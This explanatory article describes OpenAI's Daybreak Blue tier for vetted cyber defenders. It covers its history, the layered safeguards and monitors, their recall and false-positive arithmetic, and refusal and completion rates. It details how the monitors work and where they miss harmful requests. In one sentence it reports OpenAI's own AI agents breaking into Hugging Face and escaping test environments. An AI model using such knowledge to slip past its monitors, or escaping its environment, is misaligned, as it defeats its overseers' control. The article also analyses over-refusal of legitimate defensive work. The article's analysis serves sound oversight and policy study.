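# Daybreak Blue: OpenAI's general access tier for approved cyber defenders

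## What Daybreak Blue is and how it came about

Daybreak Blue is an access tier in Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity program. It lets approved defenders (people and organizations that protect computer systems) use OpenAI's general-purpose models for security work with fewer blocks than ordinary users face. OpenAI announced the tier alongside Daybreak Red on 10 August 2026, in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Blue sits between ordinary access and Red, which requires separate approval and adds models that OpenAI trained specially for security. Moon (2026) reported on both tiers in *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*; the model in that headline is part of Red.

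OpenAI recommends Blue as the starting point for most defenders. A security team at a hospital or a software firm might use it to study a suspicious file, trace how an intruder got in, or check that a patch has fixed a vulnerability. Both individuals and organizations can apply, though as of late November 2026 OpenAI accepted applications from individuals only for Blue.

OpenAI's developer documentation page *Daybreak Blue* defines the name as an alias for the company's flagship general-purpose models, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the default. A defender with Blue therefore uses the same model as other customers, but OpenAI's systems handle the defender's security requests differently. The table gives the three access levels as OpenAI described them in November 2026. Standard access covers everyone without approval and approved users who have left Daybreak switched off.

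| Level | Kind of model | Treatment of security requests | Intended uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard access | General-purpose | Ordinary safeguards | Threat modeling, secure code review, patching, general defensive work |
| Daybreak Blue | General-purpose | Reduced refusals on supported models | Vulnerability triage, secure code review, malware analysis, detection engineering, incident response, patch validation |
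| Daybreak Red | General-purpose, plus specialized cyber models | Reduced refusals on more models | Authorized penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development and validation, controlled vulnerability research |

Several of these uses have technical names. Threat modeling means working out in advance who might attack a system and how. Triage means sorting reported flaws by urgency, and detection engineering means writing the rules that raise an alarm when an attack begins. A penetration test is a break-in that the system's owner has ordered. Security people call a system's defenders the blue team and its authorized attackers the red team, and the names of the two tiers match that usage.

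### Basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw that someone can use to break security, an exploit is a working method for using it, and a patch is the repair. In its August announcement, OpenAI described a vulnerability in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the JavaScript code in web pages. V8 skipped a safety check when it converted certain values to whole numbers, so an undefined value could turn into an unexpectedly large number. If a program then used that number to pick an item from a list, V8 could wrongly treat the item as being within the list and leave out the check that would have caught the error. An exploit would use this flaw to read or overwrite memory belonging to other objects, and potentially to run the attacker's own code inside Chrome's sandbox, the walled-off area meant to contain such damage. Google supplied the patch for the flaw.

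The V8 flaw was also a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about. An attacker would generally have needed a second flaw to get past one of V8's internal security barriers, and OpenAI's researchers had that too. Attackers call a sequence of flaws used this way an exploit chain.

Knowledge of this kind is dual use, meaning that it helps both defenders and attackers. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". A programmer would type this to fix the code, but so would a thief who had copied the code and wanted a way in. The text of the request often doesn't show which of them is asking. OpenAI therefore looks at the person as well as the request, and both Daybreak tiers are based on this idea.

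A refusal can come from the safeguards around OpenAI's model or from the model itself. The system-level safeguards are software that can block, slow or reroute a request. OpenAI has also trained the model to decline some requests. Daybreak Blue mostly concerns the system-level safeguards.

OpenAI calls its general-purpose models mainline models. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, can draft a letter, fix a spreadsheet formula and review a program for flaws. A cyber model has had further training for security work. OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber on Sol and trained it to be better at tasks such as finding zero-days and developing exploit chains, and to refuse fewer high-risk requests.

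Two more terms come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for AI capabilities that could cause severe harm, by which it means death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy sets two thresholds for cybersecurity:

- **High.** The model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It may do so by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. In household terms, one burglar could now work through every ordinarily locked house in a city.
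- **Critical.** The model can find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them, with no human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from a broad goal alone. Here the burglar only has to name a bank, and the machine works out how to open a vault that nobody has opened before.

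OpenAI has committed not to release a High model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A Critical model must have safeguards even during development. GPT-5.6 Sol, the first model behind Blue, is High but below Critical. OpenAI therefore could not sell it without some protection against misuse, so it could not drop its filters for everyone when defenders complained.

### From Trusted Access to Daybreak

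The vetting program behind Blue is older than the name Daybreak. Its background is a steep rise in the models' abilities. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports OpenAI's own figures from a capture-the-flag exercise, a contest where players break into practice systems to find hidden strings of text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. That December, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach High.

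Trusted Access for Cyber followed on 5 February 2026, as a pilot alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and added automated monitoring for suspicious activity. It acknowledged that these measures might hinder developers and security professionals while it adjusted them. Under the pilot, individuals could verify their identity to reduce this friction, and a small number of organizations could use more permissive models. OpenAI also promised $10 million in credits for defensive work.

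In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), dated 14 April, OpenAI announced that it was extending the pilot to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, and adding further tiers. Customers in the highest tiers could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refused fewer requests and could reverse-engineer compiled programs without their source code. Many vetted users got the ordinary model with looser restrictions and a few got a special model, as in the later division between Blue and Red.

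OpenAI's blog post *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), published on 7 May, set out three levels of access: GPT-5.5 with its default safeguards, GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, which the company released only as a limited preview. The post included sample answers to show how the levels differed. OpenAI first asked for a working exploit for a published flaw in React Server Components, a toolkit for building websites. Defenders need such exploits to check that a fix works. At the default level, the system flagged the chat or the model declined and offered safer help, such as a version scanner. With Trusted Access, GPT-5.5 wrote a deliberately vulnerable demonstration server, an exploit and a set of instructions. OpenAI then asked for a test of the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access offered only a check that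 involved no exploit, while GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack and tried it on a local copy. OpenAI picked these examples itself, so they are good evidence of where it meant to draw the lines but not of how reliably the models kept to them.

OpenAI launched Daybreak four days later, on 11 May 2026, according to the launch post reproduced in Engadget's *Daybreak is OpenAI's response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos*. On the program's first web page, *Frontier AI for cyber defenders*, OpenAI described it as an effort to build security into software from the start, using its models, its coding agent Codex and a group of security companies. The page kept the three levels from the week before. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches Daybreak to take on Anthropic’s Mythos in cyber defence* (2026) reported eight launch partners, including Cisco, Cloudflare and CrowdStrike, and described the launch as a challenge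 to Mythos, a model that OpenAI's rival Anthropic had released to only about a dozen organizations.

The names Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak have caused some confusion because OpenAI changed how they relate. In June, its help page introduced Trusted Access for Cyber as the "governance model" for Daybreak, meaning the rules on who may use what. OpenAI now calls that vetting program Daybreak Access, and its levels are Blue and Red. Daybreak is the wider offering, which also includes security software and partnerships.

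On 22 June, OpenAI kept the same access levels but expanded what they offered. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber was now more capable as well as more permissive. It scored 85.6% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI also updated Codex Security, its tool for scanning and repairing code, and opened a partner program for security vendors. With the security firm Trail of Bits, it founded Patch the Planet to help open-source maintainers fix reported flaws. The company argued that the bottleneck was now fixing flaws rather than finding them. It still recommended GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access, the direct predecessor of Blue, for most defenders.

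### The two tiers of August 2026

Three days before the August announcement, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), making Astra the first model it placed at that level. At the time of the announcement, OpenAI was also still investigating how its own AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* reported the new tiers alongside a string of such escapes from test environments, which had led some experts to ask whether AI companies were isolating their models properly.

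OpenAI loosened its safeguards for defenders because, it wrote, the filters that screen security requests for misuse "can also block legitimate defensive work". For example, an analyst's question about how a piece of malware hides itself may closely resemble a question from the malware's author. Blue was meant to remove that screening for approved users of GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI's help pages describe the change more cautiously, as reduced refusals with most existing safeguards still in force. The company acknowledged that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk, both from people who misuse them and from models that misbehave. It judged the risk worth taking because attackers would soon have similar tools, leaving defenders less and less time to prepare.

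Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had been getting high refusal rates from several companies' leading models, so the problem was not limited to OpenAI. Neither Axios nor OpenAI gave a figure for how often the filters blocked routine defensive requests, so it is hard to judge how large a problem Blue had to solve.

The old levels map fairly directly onto the new names. GPT-5.5 with default safeguards corresponds to standard access, GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak Blue, and GPT-5.5-Cyber to Daybreak Red. The intended uses support this mapping. In June OpenAI assigned vulnerability triage, malware analysis, detection engineering and patch validation to the middle level, and it now lists all four for Blue. Red teaming, penetration testing and exploit development likewise moved from GPT-5.5-Cyber to Red.

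Customers who already had Trusted Access, or even GPT-5.5-Cyber, did not receive Red automatically and had to seek separate approval. Unlike "GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access", the new names don't tie an access level to one model, so OpenAI can keep the name Blue when it changes the models behind it, as it has since done with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

Access expanded most for security vendors that day. In a companion post, *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), OpenAI opened both tiers to approved partners such as Accenture, IBM and Palo Alto Networks, for use in their own products and client work. In June it had offered partners only GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access. A company with no approval of its own can now benefit from Blue through its security provider, but only the provider can access the model directly.

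## Which safeguards Blue relaxes and which stay in place

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with GPT-5.6 on 9 July, gives the most detailed public account of the safeguards around Blue's default model. GPT-5.6 comes in three models: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper option; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI trains them to decline some requests, monitors their internal signals and conversations as they work, and restricts accounts that appear dangerous. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts, so the July description also covers the newer models behind Blue.

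OpenAI designed these layers mainly against long, organized attacks. The disasters it most wants to prevent are a self-spreading attack on widely used software, an intrusion into industrial control systems and a multibillion-dollar break-in at international banks. It also wants to stop small, moderately skilled groups from attacking large numbers of poorly protected targets. Such attacks would take dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, and needing a new trick to get past the safeguards each time would make them slow and expensive. OpenAI therefore worries less about a single harmful answer than about a universal jailbreak, a trick that works on many forbidden requests without changes.

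### A malware sample under standard access

Suppose an analyst at a hospital finds a suspicious script on a nurse's laptop. The analyst pastes it into Codex and asks GPT-5.6 Sol to unscramble the code, explain how it hides from antivirus software and write a rule to detect it on other machines. OpenAI doesn't publish enough detail to predict the result at every step, but the July card shows which checks would apply to the request.

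As a first safeguard, OpenAI trained all three models not to produce security content that its policies forbid. The policies let everyone do some dual-use work, such as security education, debugging, automating a company security team's routine tasks, and looking for vulnerabilities in code with the model's help. They forbid plainly malicious work, such as developing advanced malware and spreading it indiscriminately. They also forbid some research that could be dangerous if misused, including long vulnerability searches that an AI agent runs by itself and chained attacks on other people's live systems. The analyst's request resembles routine security work, so Sol should start to answer it.

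In the PDF version of the card, OpenAI reports that on its safety tests for security requests, Sol scored 0.981 out of 1 on data from real use and 0.998 on synthetic data, compared with 0.928 and 0.975 for GPT-5.5. If these scores count only unsafe answers, as the main biology scores do, a model that refused everything would get a perfect 1. For biology, OpenAI also measured how often Sol avoided refusing harmless requests, and Sol scored 0.989. It reported no such figure for security, where defenders were complaining.

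Activation classifiers check Sol's answer while Sol is producing it. They are programs that monitor activations, the numbers a language model computes as it processes text, for patterns that tend to come before harmful content. When a classifier finds such a pattern, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content. If the check confirms that the content is harmful, the system blocks the answer. Otherwise, it resumes sending text. OpenAI introduced this system with GPT-5.6, uses it for higher-risk cases and trains the classifiers separately for each model. Sol and Terra have the system, but Luna doesn't.

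An explanation of how a script evades antivirus software contains much of the same information as instructions for writing such a script, so the analyst's answer could well pause here. On a help page about these delays, OpenAI says Codex users see a notice that the request needs additional safety checks, with an offer to retry on a faster model. That model is Luna, which skips these checks but is less capable. If the answer passes, it continues automatically, and if it fails, the user sees "This content can't be shown". OpenAI doesn't name the activation classifiers on that page, but the description fits them.

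Every conversation also goes through a two-stage scan. In the first stage, a fast topical classifier checks whether the content concerns security, or biology and chemistry, without assessing harm. The hospital analyst would almost certainly trigger it, as would a student revising for a security exam. For Sol and Terra, OpenAI combines classifiers that use the models' activations with updated versions of its GPT-5.5 classifiers, and a flag from any of them sends the content to the second stage.

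The second stage is the safety reasoner, a separate AI model that OpenAI trained to apply its safety rules. The reasoner checks Sol's answer against a taxonomy of dangerous activity and blocks answers in the high-risk categories. Its limits go beyond the refusals trained into Sol, so it may block an answer that Sol would otherwise give. For users outside the trusted access program, it also restricts some dual-use help. OpenAI's examples are large-scale vulnerability research by AI agents and the development of exploit chains.

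A plain explanation of the hospital's script, with a detection rule, would probably pass. The outcome is less certain if the analyst also wants a cleaned-up copy that runs in a test lab, because the answer would contain working malware. The help page advises users whose content is blocked to ask for a defensive outcome and leave out exploit details they don't need, but those details are often what a malware analyst is studying.

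The remaining layer applies to the whole account. Many risky-looking requests can trigger additional checks on everything the account sends to Sol or Terra. For example, if the script turns out to be part of an outbreak and the analyst sends dozens of samples in a week, even a request to draft a memo to the nurses could face these checks. They are temporary, but new risky-looking activity extends them. Pressing the thumbs-down button sends feedback to OpenAI but doesn't lift the checks.

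More serious cases go to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. OpenAI may then add monitoring, apply stricter blocking, limit access to the most capable models, or suspend or ban the account. It may also invite the user to apply for trusted access. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" in the July card and acknowledges that its systems may flag valuable defensive work, which is why it expanded trusted access.

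Companies that connect their own software to OpenAI's models through its API face somewhat different rules. *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI's guide for these developers, warns that OpenAI may temporarily cut off access when suspicious activity passes a threshold. The customer's software then receives an error labeled `cyber_policy`. If the customer hasn't given each user a separate identifier, the whole organization can lose access. One analyst's malware work at the hospital could then shut down a tool that other departments use. Customers can appeal if they need access back before a seven-day period ends. For organizations with Zero Data Retention, an arrangement under which OpenAI doesn't keep their data, the system can also block individual requests, sometimes partway through an answer.

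### How often the monitor is right

OpenAI tested the two-stage monitor on difficult cases from real traffic, its own investigations of misuse, and synthetic examples of behavior it hadn't yet seen in use. The card reports the results as recall, the share of harmful cases that a system flags.

| What OpenAI measured | Recall, security | Recall, biology |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 80.6% | 94.8% |
| User prompts | 74.9% | 87.7% |
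| Model's generated answers | 79.8% | 89.7% |

The monitor missed about one in five harmful security cases. This is not the share of attacks that would succeed, because OpenAI chose hard cases and an attacker must also get past the model's training and the account checks. If the overall detection rate counts a case as caught when either the prompt or the answer is flagged, checking prompts adds less than one percentage point to checking answers alone, so the two checks would miss mostly the same cases. Checking prompts adds more in biology, where the overall rate is five points higher than the rate for answers alone.

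A monitor can also easily achieve high recall by flagging many harmless requests. Judging it therefore requires its false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests it wrongly flags, which the card doesn't give. OpenAI does report in the card that its safeguards for Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models, and that this can create friction for harmless users. It doesn't estimate how much of the additional blocking affects them. In its API guide, OpenAI expects the safeguards to affect "only a small portion of traffic", but it doesn't give a number.

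The closest published figures are for biology. The Astra card includes a test by SecureBio, a biosecurity group, in which GPT-5.6 Sol allowed 99% of harmless requests and refused 66.2% of those that SecureBio thought it should refuse. GPT-6 Astra, with its safeguards, allowed 95.3% of the harmless requests and refused 82.9% of the others. The implied error rates on harmless requests, 1% for Sol and 4.7% for Astra, include evasive answers from the model as well as outright blocks, so they aren't false-positive rates for the monitor alone. The rate for security requests could be quite different.

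When attackers are rare, most of a monitor's flags can be wrong even if its false-positive rate is low. In a hypothetical million requests, 0.1% are malicious. The monitor catches 80.6% of those, matching its recall in OpenAI's test, and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate requests. The 0.1% and 1% figures are made up for the example.

| | Malicious | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 806 | 9,990 | 10,796 |
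| Not flagged | 194 | 989,010 | 989,204 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,796 flags, only 806 are correct, or about 7%. The general formula, with *r* for recall, *p* for the share of requests that are malicious and *f* for the false-positive rate, is:

share of flags that are correct = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Catching more attackers would hardly change the result. At 99% recall, about 9% of flags would be correct. Reducing false alarms would help much more. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 45% of flags would be correct. For half the flags to be correct at the original recall, the monitor could wrongly flag only about 1 in 1,240 legitimate requests.

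The 9,990 wrong flags would probably fall mostly on users with security questions, because the topical classifier should filter out requests about recipes and holiday plans before they reach the reasoner. If 20,000 of the million requests concerned security, including all 1,000 malicious ones, and every wrong flag fell within this group, the monitor would flag more than half of the 19,000 legitimate security requests, even though its false-positive rate across all traffic was only 1%. This is an extreme case, but it shows how a filter that most customers never notice could make the model almost useless to a security team.

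False flags are more likely to interrupt long tasks. An agent investigating an intrusion may send 50 requests in one session. If each had an independent 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, the session would have about a 40% chance of at least one interruption.

There are reports of such interruptions, but no reliable count. *Guardian false positive crisis* (Vaughan, 2026) collects complaints that Codex users posted between May and July 2026. The users, who included security professionals, engineers who keep online services running and game designers, described interrupted sessions, hidden responses and flags on their accounts. The article also describes a faulty update on 9 July, after which a Codex component called Guardian mistook ordinary uploads of code to private storage for data theft. OpenAI withdrew the update within four days. The collection confirms that false positives happened,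 but it doesn't show how common they were because it includes only people who complained. It also mixes errors by the security classifier with the Guardian fault, which Daybreak Blue may not have been able to prevent.

### The same request under Blue

Suppose the hospital analyst is approved for Blue. Approval alone changes nothing, because the Daybreak switch in Codex is off by default, according to OpenAI's overview help page.

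With the switch on, the analyst still uses Sol with the same safety training. Sol may therefore refuse a request even when no outside filter blocks it. OpenAI's August announcement gives the example of penetration tests on live production systems. The hospital's request is much milder, so Sol should again begin to answer.

OpenAI hasn't said whether it turns off the activation classifiers for Blue users, makes them less sensitive, or leaves them alone and changes only the check that follows a pause. If it changed only the check, an analyst might still have to wait but would get the answer more often. Blue users who choose GPT-6 Luna probably don't encounter these classifiers, since OpenAI uses the same safeguards for that model as for GPT-5.6 Luna.

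The topical classifier would presumably behave the same, because the script is as much about security as before. The main change is probably in the safety reasoner. In the July card, OpenAI states that vetted users may get more permissive settings for the additional limits on dual-use help. Malware analysis is one of Blue's intended uses, so the reasoner should allow Sol's explanation even where it includes unscrambled malicious code. Under standard access, the system might have blocked the same answer.

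OpenAI still monitors the account. It hasn't said whether an approved analyst can send more malware samples than other users before the additional checks begin, though it would make little sense to approve someone for this work and then restrict them for doing it. Blue doesn't loosen OpenAI's usage policies, which forbid cyber abuse, including dual-use work done with malicious intent or without proper authorization. An analyst who used the hospital's Blue access to break into another hospital would violate this rule even if no filter blocked the request.

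The analyst might next ask for a version of the script that antivirus software can't recognize. A defender could want one, for instance to test the hospital's detection rule, but the request now looks much more like an attacker's. OpenAI warns on its troubleshooting page that even approved users may see a safety message when a request appears high-risk, seems to go beyond ordinary defense or is too ambiguous. The system might block the request, slow it down or send it to a fallback model. Sol might also decline it. OpenAI asks customers to contact support if the system blocks a clearly defensive request.

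### Conflicting descriptions of the change

OpenAI has described Blue's effect on the system-level safeguards in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In its August announcement, it wrote that Blue access "removes those guardrails", meaning the filters on security requests. Axios took this literally and described Blue as GPT-5.6 Sol "without its system-level cyber guardrails".

The July card gives a more limited description, stating that OpenAI's trusted access programs "do not remove monitoring or permit the highest-risk categories of assistance". The programs allow narrowly defined dual-use help and keep some blocks and enforcement in place. Later help pages are consistent with the card. According to the troubleshooting page, Daybreak reduces some blocks but "does not remove every safeguard", and the messages that remain can come from the system-level safeguards as well as the model. The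 developer page for Blue describes safeguards "calibrated for defensive cybersecurity work".

The July card predates the name Blue and refers only to Trusted Access for Cyber, so applying it to Blue is an inference, but there is good evidence for it. The uses the card lists for trusted access, including malware analysis, match Blue's. In September, OpenAI repeated the sentence about monitoring in the Astra card, which discusses Blue by name. The more cautious wording therefore appeared both before and after the August announcement, so a change of policy is unlikely to explain the conflict.

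The two descriptions fit together better if "those guardrails" means only the additional limits on dual-use work. According to the July card, the monitor applies these limits to users outside trusted access and also blocks the most dangerous help for everyone. Blue could therefore lift many of the additional limits for a malware analyst, for example, while still monitoring the conversation. The August announcement supports this reading, since OpenAI lists monitoring among its controls on both tiers and promises to improve it within weeks.

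OpenAI hasn't offered this explanation, and it doesn't fully justify the August wording. That post implies that any refusal under Blue must come from the model, but the help pages contradict this. Some safety messages after approval have a simple cause, such as a switch that is still off, but OpenAI also lists causes that can apply when the customer has set everything up correctly, so "reduces" is the more accurate word.

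The reduction can still be large. In OpenAI's tests, Sol completed far more proof-of-concept exploit tasks with Blue than without it. This suggests that system-level safeguards, rather than the model's training, had blocked most of those tasks.

It is harder to tell exactly which limits Blue lifts. The July card mentions helping trusted users with large-scale vulnerability research and exploit chains, but the program at the time included customers with GPT-5.5-Cyber as well as those with the ordinary model. OpenAI assigns exploit-chain validation to Red on another version of its overview page. So Blue probably loosens the limits on finding vulnerabilities more than the limits on chaining exploits.

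In the table, "not stated publicly" means OpenAI has confirmed that monitoring continues in general but hasn't explained how that part works under Blue.

| Layer | Under Blue | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Model's safety training | Kept | Blue uses the same model, which still refuses some requests |
| Activation classifiers | Not stated publicly | They may still pause answers from Sol; Luna doesn't have them |
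| Topical classifier | Not stated publicly | It sorts by subject, so it has no obvious need to change |
| Safety reasoner: additional limits on dual-use help | Relaxed | Vetted users get a more permissive configuration |
| Safety reasoner: blocks on the highest-risk help | Kept | Trusted access doesn't permit this help |
| Account-level enforcement | Kept | OpenAI hasn't said whether approved users have different thresholds |
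| Usage policies | Kept | Work must be lawful and authorized |

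## What Blue still refuses and which models it leaves unchanged

Blue loosens the filters around a model but doesn't change the model's training, so Sol can still refuse a request that the filters allow. Blue also works on only some of OpenAI's models, so a defender who switches to a newer one may return to ordinary safeguards without noticing, even with Daybreak switched on.

### A test of advanced requests

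In its August announcement, OpenAI reported its models' Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate, which measures how often they answer requests for advanced, mostly offensive security work. This work includes exploit chains, authentication bypass (getting past a login check without valid credentials) and privilege escalation (turning an ordinary user's rights on a computer into an administrator's). OpenAI wrote the test itself and ran each model at the highest publicly available reasoning level, the setting at which a model works longest before it answers.

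| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue raised Sol's score by half a percentage point. Out of 1,000 such requests, Sol would complete 15 under standard access and 20 with Blue. The gain may be due to chance, and OpenAI didn't say how many requests it tested. If each setting had a separate random sample, a half-point difference would be statistically significant by the usual standard only with about 5,300 requests per sample. Fewer would be enough if both settings received the same requests.

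Blue makes so little difference because a completed request has to clear two hurdles. Sol must be willing to answer, and the system-level safeguards must let the answer through. If *w* is the share of requests that Sol is willing to answer, and *a* is the share of those answers that the safeguards allow, then:

completion rate = *w* × *a*

Lifting filters raises only *a*, which can't exceed 1, so the score can't exceed *w*. If Blue lifted every filter that matters for these requests, *w* would be 2.0%, meaning that Sol itself would refuse 98% of them. The score of 1.5% under standard access would then mean that the filters blocked a quarter of the requests Sol would have answered. The true *w* may be somewhat higher because Blue keeps some filters, but OpenAI also attributes the remaining refusals to the model.

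On OpenAI's proof-of-concept exploit tasks, where Blue made a large difference, *w* was high and *a* was low under standard access.

GPT-5.6-Cyber scored so much higher because OpenAI had trained it to refuse less. The best evidence is that it beat GPT-5.5-Cyber by 37.7 percentage points when both ran under Red, so the access level can't explain the gap. Security researchers had complained to OpenAI about persistent refusals from the older model. Comparing GPT-5.6-Cyber with Sol under Blue is less informative because both the model and the tier differ. OpenAI didn't include a score for Sol under Red, which would have separated the two effects.

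The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* points out that the scores measure willingness, not skill. OpenAI says the test measures how often models respond, and doesn't mention checking whether their code works. A more willing model isn't always more capable. On a difficult exploit benchmark, for example, Sol with Blue did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber at the standard length.

GPT-5.6-Cyber has nevertheless found serious flaws in real software. Besides the two in V8, OpenAI reported at least five in a popular mobile operating system, three critical ones in a popular database, and more than 400 in the kernel, or core, of a popular operating system. It didn't name those products because repairs were still under way, so outsiders couldn't check the findings. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps, which had early access, said that the model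 had finished in under a day work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of occasional effort. He added that fewer unnecessary refusals help authorized researchers keep their momentum. OpenAI chose this testimonial for its own announcement, but it describes an effect of refusals that a completion rate doesn't measure.

The completion rate is a poor guide to Blue's value for ordinary defense. OpenAI designed the test to show what GPT-5.6-Cyber adds, and took the requests from the kind of work it assigns to Red. The hospital analyst who wants a malicious script explained, or a rule to detect it, would send none of these requests. Blue's score of 2.0% therefore doesn't mean that Blue refuses 98% of security requests. Completion rates for malware analysis, incident response and Blue's other listed uses, with and without Blue, would be much more informative.

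A higher score also isn't always better. A request for a way around a login can come from someone with permission to test it or someone who wants to rob the account holder. OpenAI's description of the test doesn't mention any requests that a model should refuse, so a model could score 95.0% either by recognizing legitimate work or by agreeing to nearly everything.

### Requests near the boundary

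OpenAI's lists of intended uses give only a rough idea of where Blue stops. The mid-November version of its overview help page lists malware analysis under both defensive operations and authorized offensive testing. In August, the description of Blue included vulnerability discovery, but the November lists replace this with vulnerability triage and put "controlled vulnerability research" under Red. Even standard access lets programmers use the model to look for flaws in their code, so the new wording probably concerns long searches for unknown flaws more than everyday code review.

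Requests are difficult when a defender has a good reason to make them but an attacker would use the same words. For example, a hospital might give a security firm written permission to attack its live appointment system while patients are using it. OpenAI's rules allow this because customers may test systems that they own or have explicit authorization to test. But OpenAI acknowledged in August that Sol may still refuse to carry out such a test under Blue.

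Sol's caution has some justification, because the model generally can't verify a contract described in a chat, and a live test can do damage even when everyone involved is honest. For example, a failed exploit might take the appointment system offline for a morning. OpenAI advises all Daybreak customers to run security work in controlled environments without access to sensitive production systems. The hospital's testers could therefore use Blue on an isolated copy, where a mistake would do less harm. If they need to test the live system, Red is the tier OpenAI intends for penetration testing, although the company warns that some safeguards can apply there too.

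Customers may confuse the Daybreak Red access tier with Daybreak Red Team, a component of OpenAI's Daybreak plugin for Codex that supports authorized security assessments. OpenAI presents the plugin separately from the access tiers on its overview page, and using the component doesn't mean that a customer has Daybreak Red.

Bypassing a password store is harder to defend as routine work. Macs keep passwords and encryption keys in Keychain, which prompts the user for permission before releasing certain secrets to a program. OpenAI asked its models for a tool that would avoid those prompts and decrypt the cookies saved by Chrome. Some cookies keep a person logged in to websites, so anyone who steals them may be able to enter that person's accounts without a password.

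Only GPT-5.6-Cyber answered. Sol refused under both standard access and Blue, in almost the same words, which suggests that the refusal came from the model's training both times. GPT-5.5-Cyber also refused, even under Red, so getting an answer required the right model as well as approval for the higher tier.

A thief would want such a tool, but the hospital's red team might also want it to show what an intruder could take from an unlocked laptop. A detection engineer might want to watch the theft in a lab in order to write a rule against it. Blue doesn't help the red team with this. The engineer could probably still get useful help by asking which traces this kind of theft leaves, since that question doesn't require a working tool.

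OpenAI may have moved this limit during 2026. *OpenAI Unveils GPT-5.5-Cyber Amid Growing AI Cybersecurity Race* reports that in May the safeguards still blocked vetted users from credential theft, malware deployment, attacks on other people's systems, and persistence (methods that let an intruder stay in a system). The article is a second-hand summary, and it may refer only to clearly malicious use. If so, OpenAI could have kept the rule against stealing credentials while letting approved researchers build a tool that shows how the theft works. The single Keychain example isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

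### Proving that a patched flaw was exploitable

OpenAI's instructions conflict most on a much more common task, checking that a patch works. The hospital has installed a patch for a published vulnerability. The most convincing test is to run the same exploit against both versions of the software and confirm that it only succeeds on the old one. A small exploit written only to demonstrate a flaw is called a proof of concept.

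In the mid-November version of its overview page, OpenAI assigned proof-of-concept exploit development to Red and patch validation to Blue. This suggests that Blue customers are allowed to check a patch without being able to request an exploit, which would be the best way to test it.

OpenAI's setup guide for business customers, *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, dates from about the same time but suggests otherwise. It recommends Blue as the starting point for most companies, then proposes that customers confirm their access by asking for a proof-of-concept exploit for a known flaw in React Server Components, the website toolkit from OpenAI's examples in May. The test must be authorized and stay on the customer's own machine. OpenAI's example of a successful result uses the exploit to validate the patch. The vulnerable version writes a marker to show that the exploit worked, and the patched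 version rejects the same input.

The guide doesn't reserve this check for Red customers, but OpenAI calls the successful result "one possible outcome, not a guaranteed response". In its example of a refusal, the model offers instead to document the flaw's effects and build a defensive verifier, a program that checks for the flaw. A refusal may have an ordinary cause, such as an outdated credential or the wrong model, or it may mean that the request has reached what OpenAI calls a "policy boundary". A Blue customer can't tell which from the message alone, and must first check the account, the settings and the model, then contact support if they are all correct.

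The most plausible way to reconcile the two pages is that Blue covers a local demonstration of one known flaw, while Red covers the development of new exploits, exploit chains and attacks on live targets. This fits OpenAI's examples from May, in which GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access, Blue's predecessor, wrote an exploit for a React flaw but refused to attack a live website. It also fits Sol's results on proof-of-concept tasks under Blue. By 30 November, OpenAI had also removed the mention of proof-of-concept development from its overview page and described Red's uses as "advanced, authorized security assessments and controlled vulnerability research". OpenAI hasn't stated the rule in this form, though, and customers would benefit if it did.

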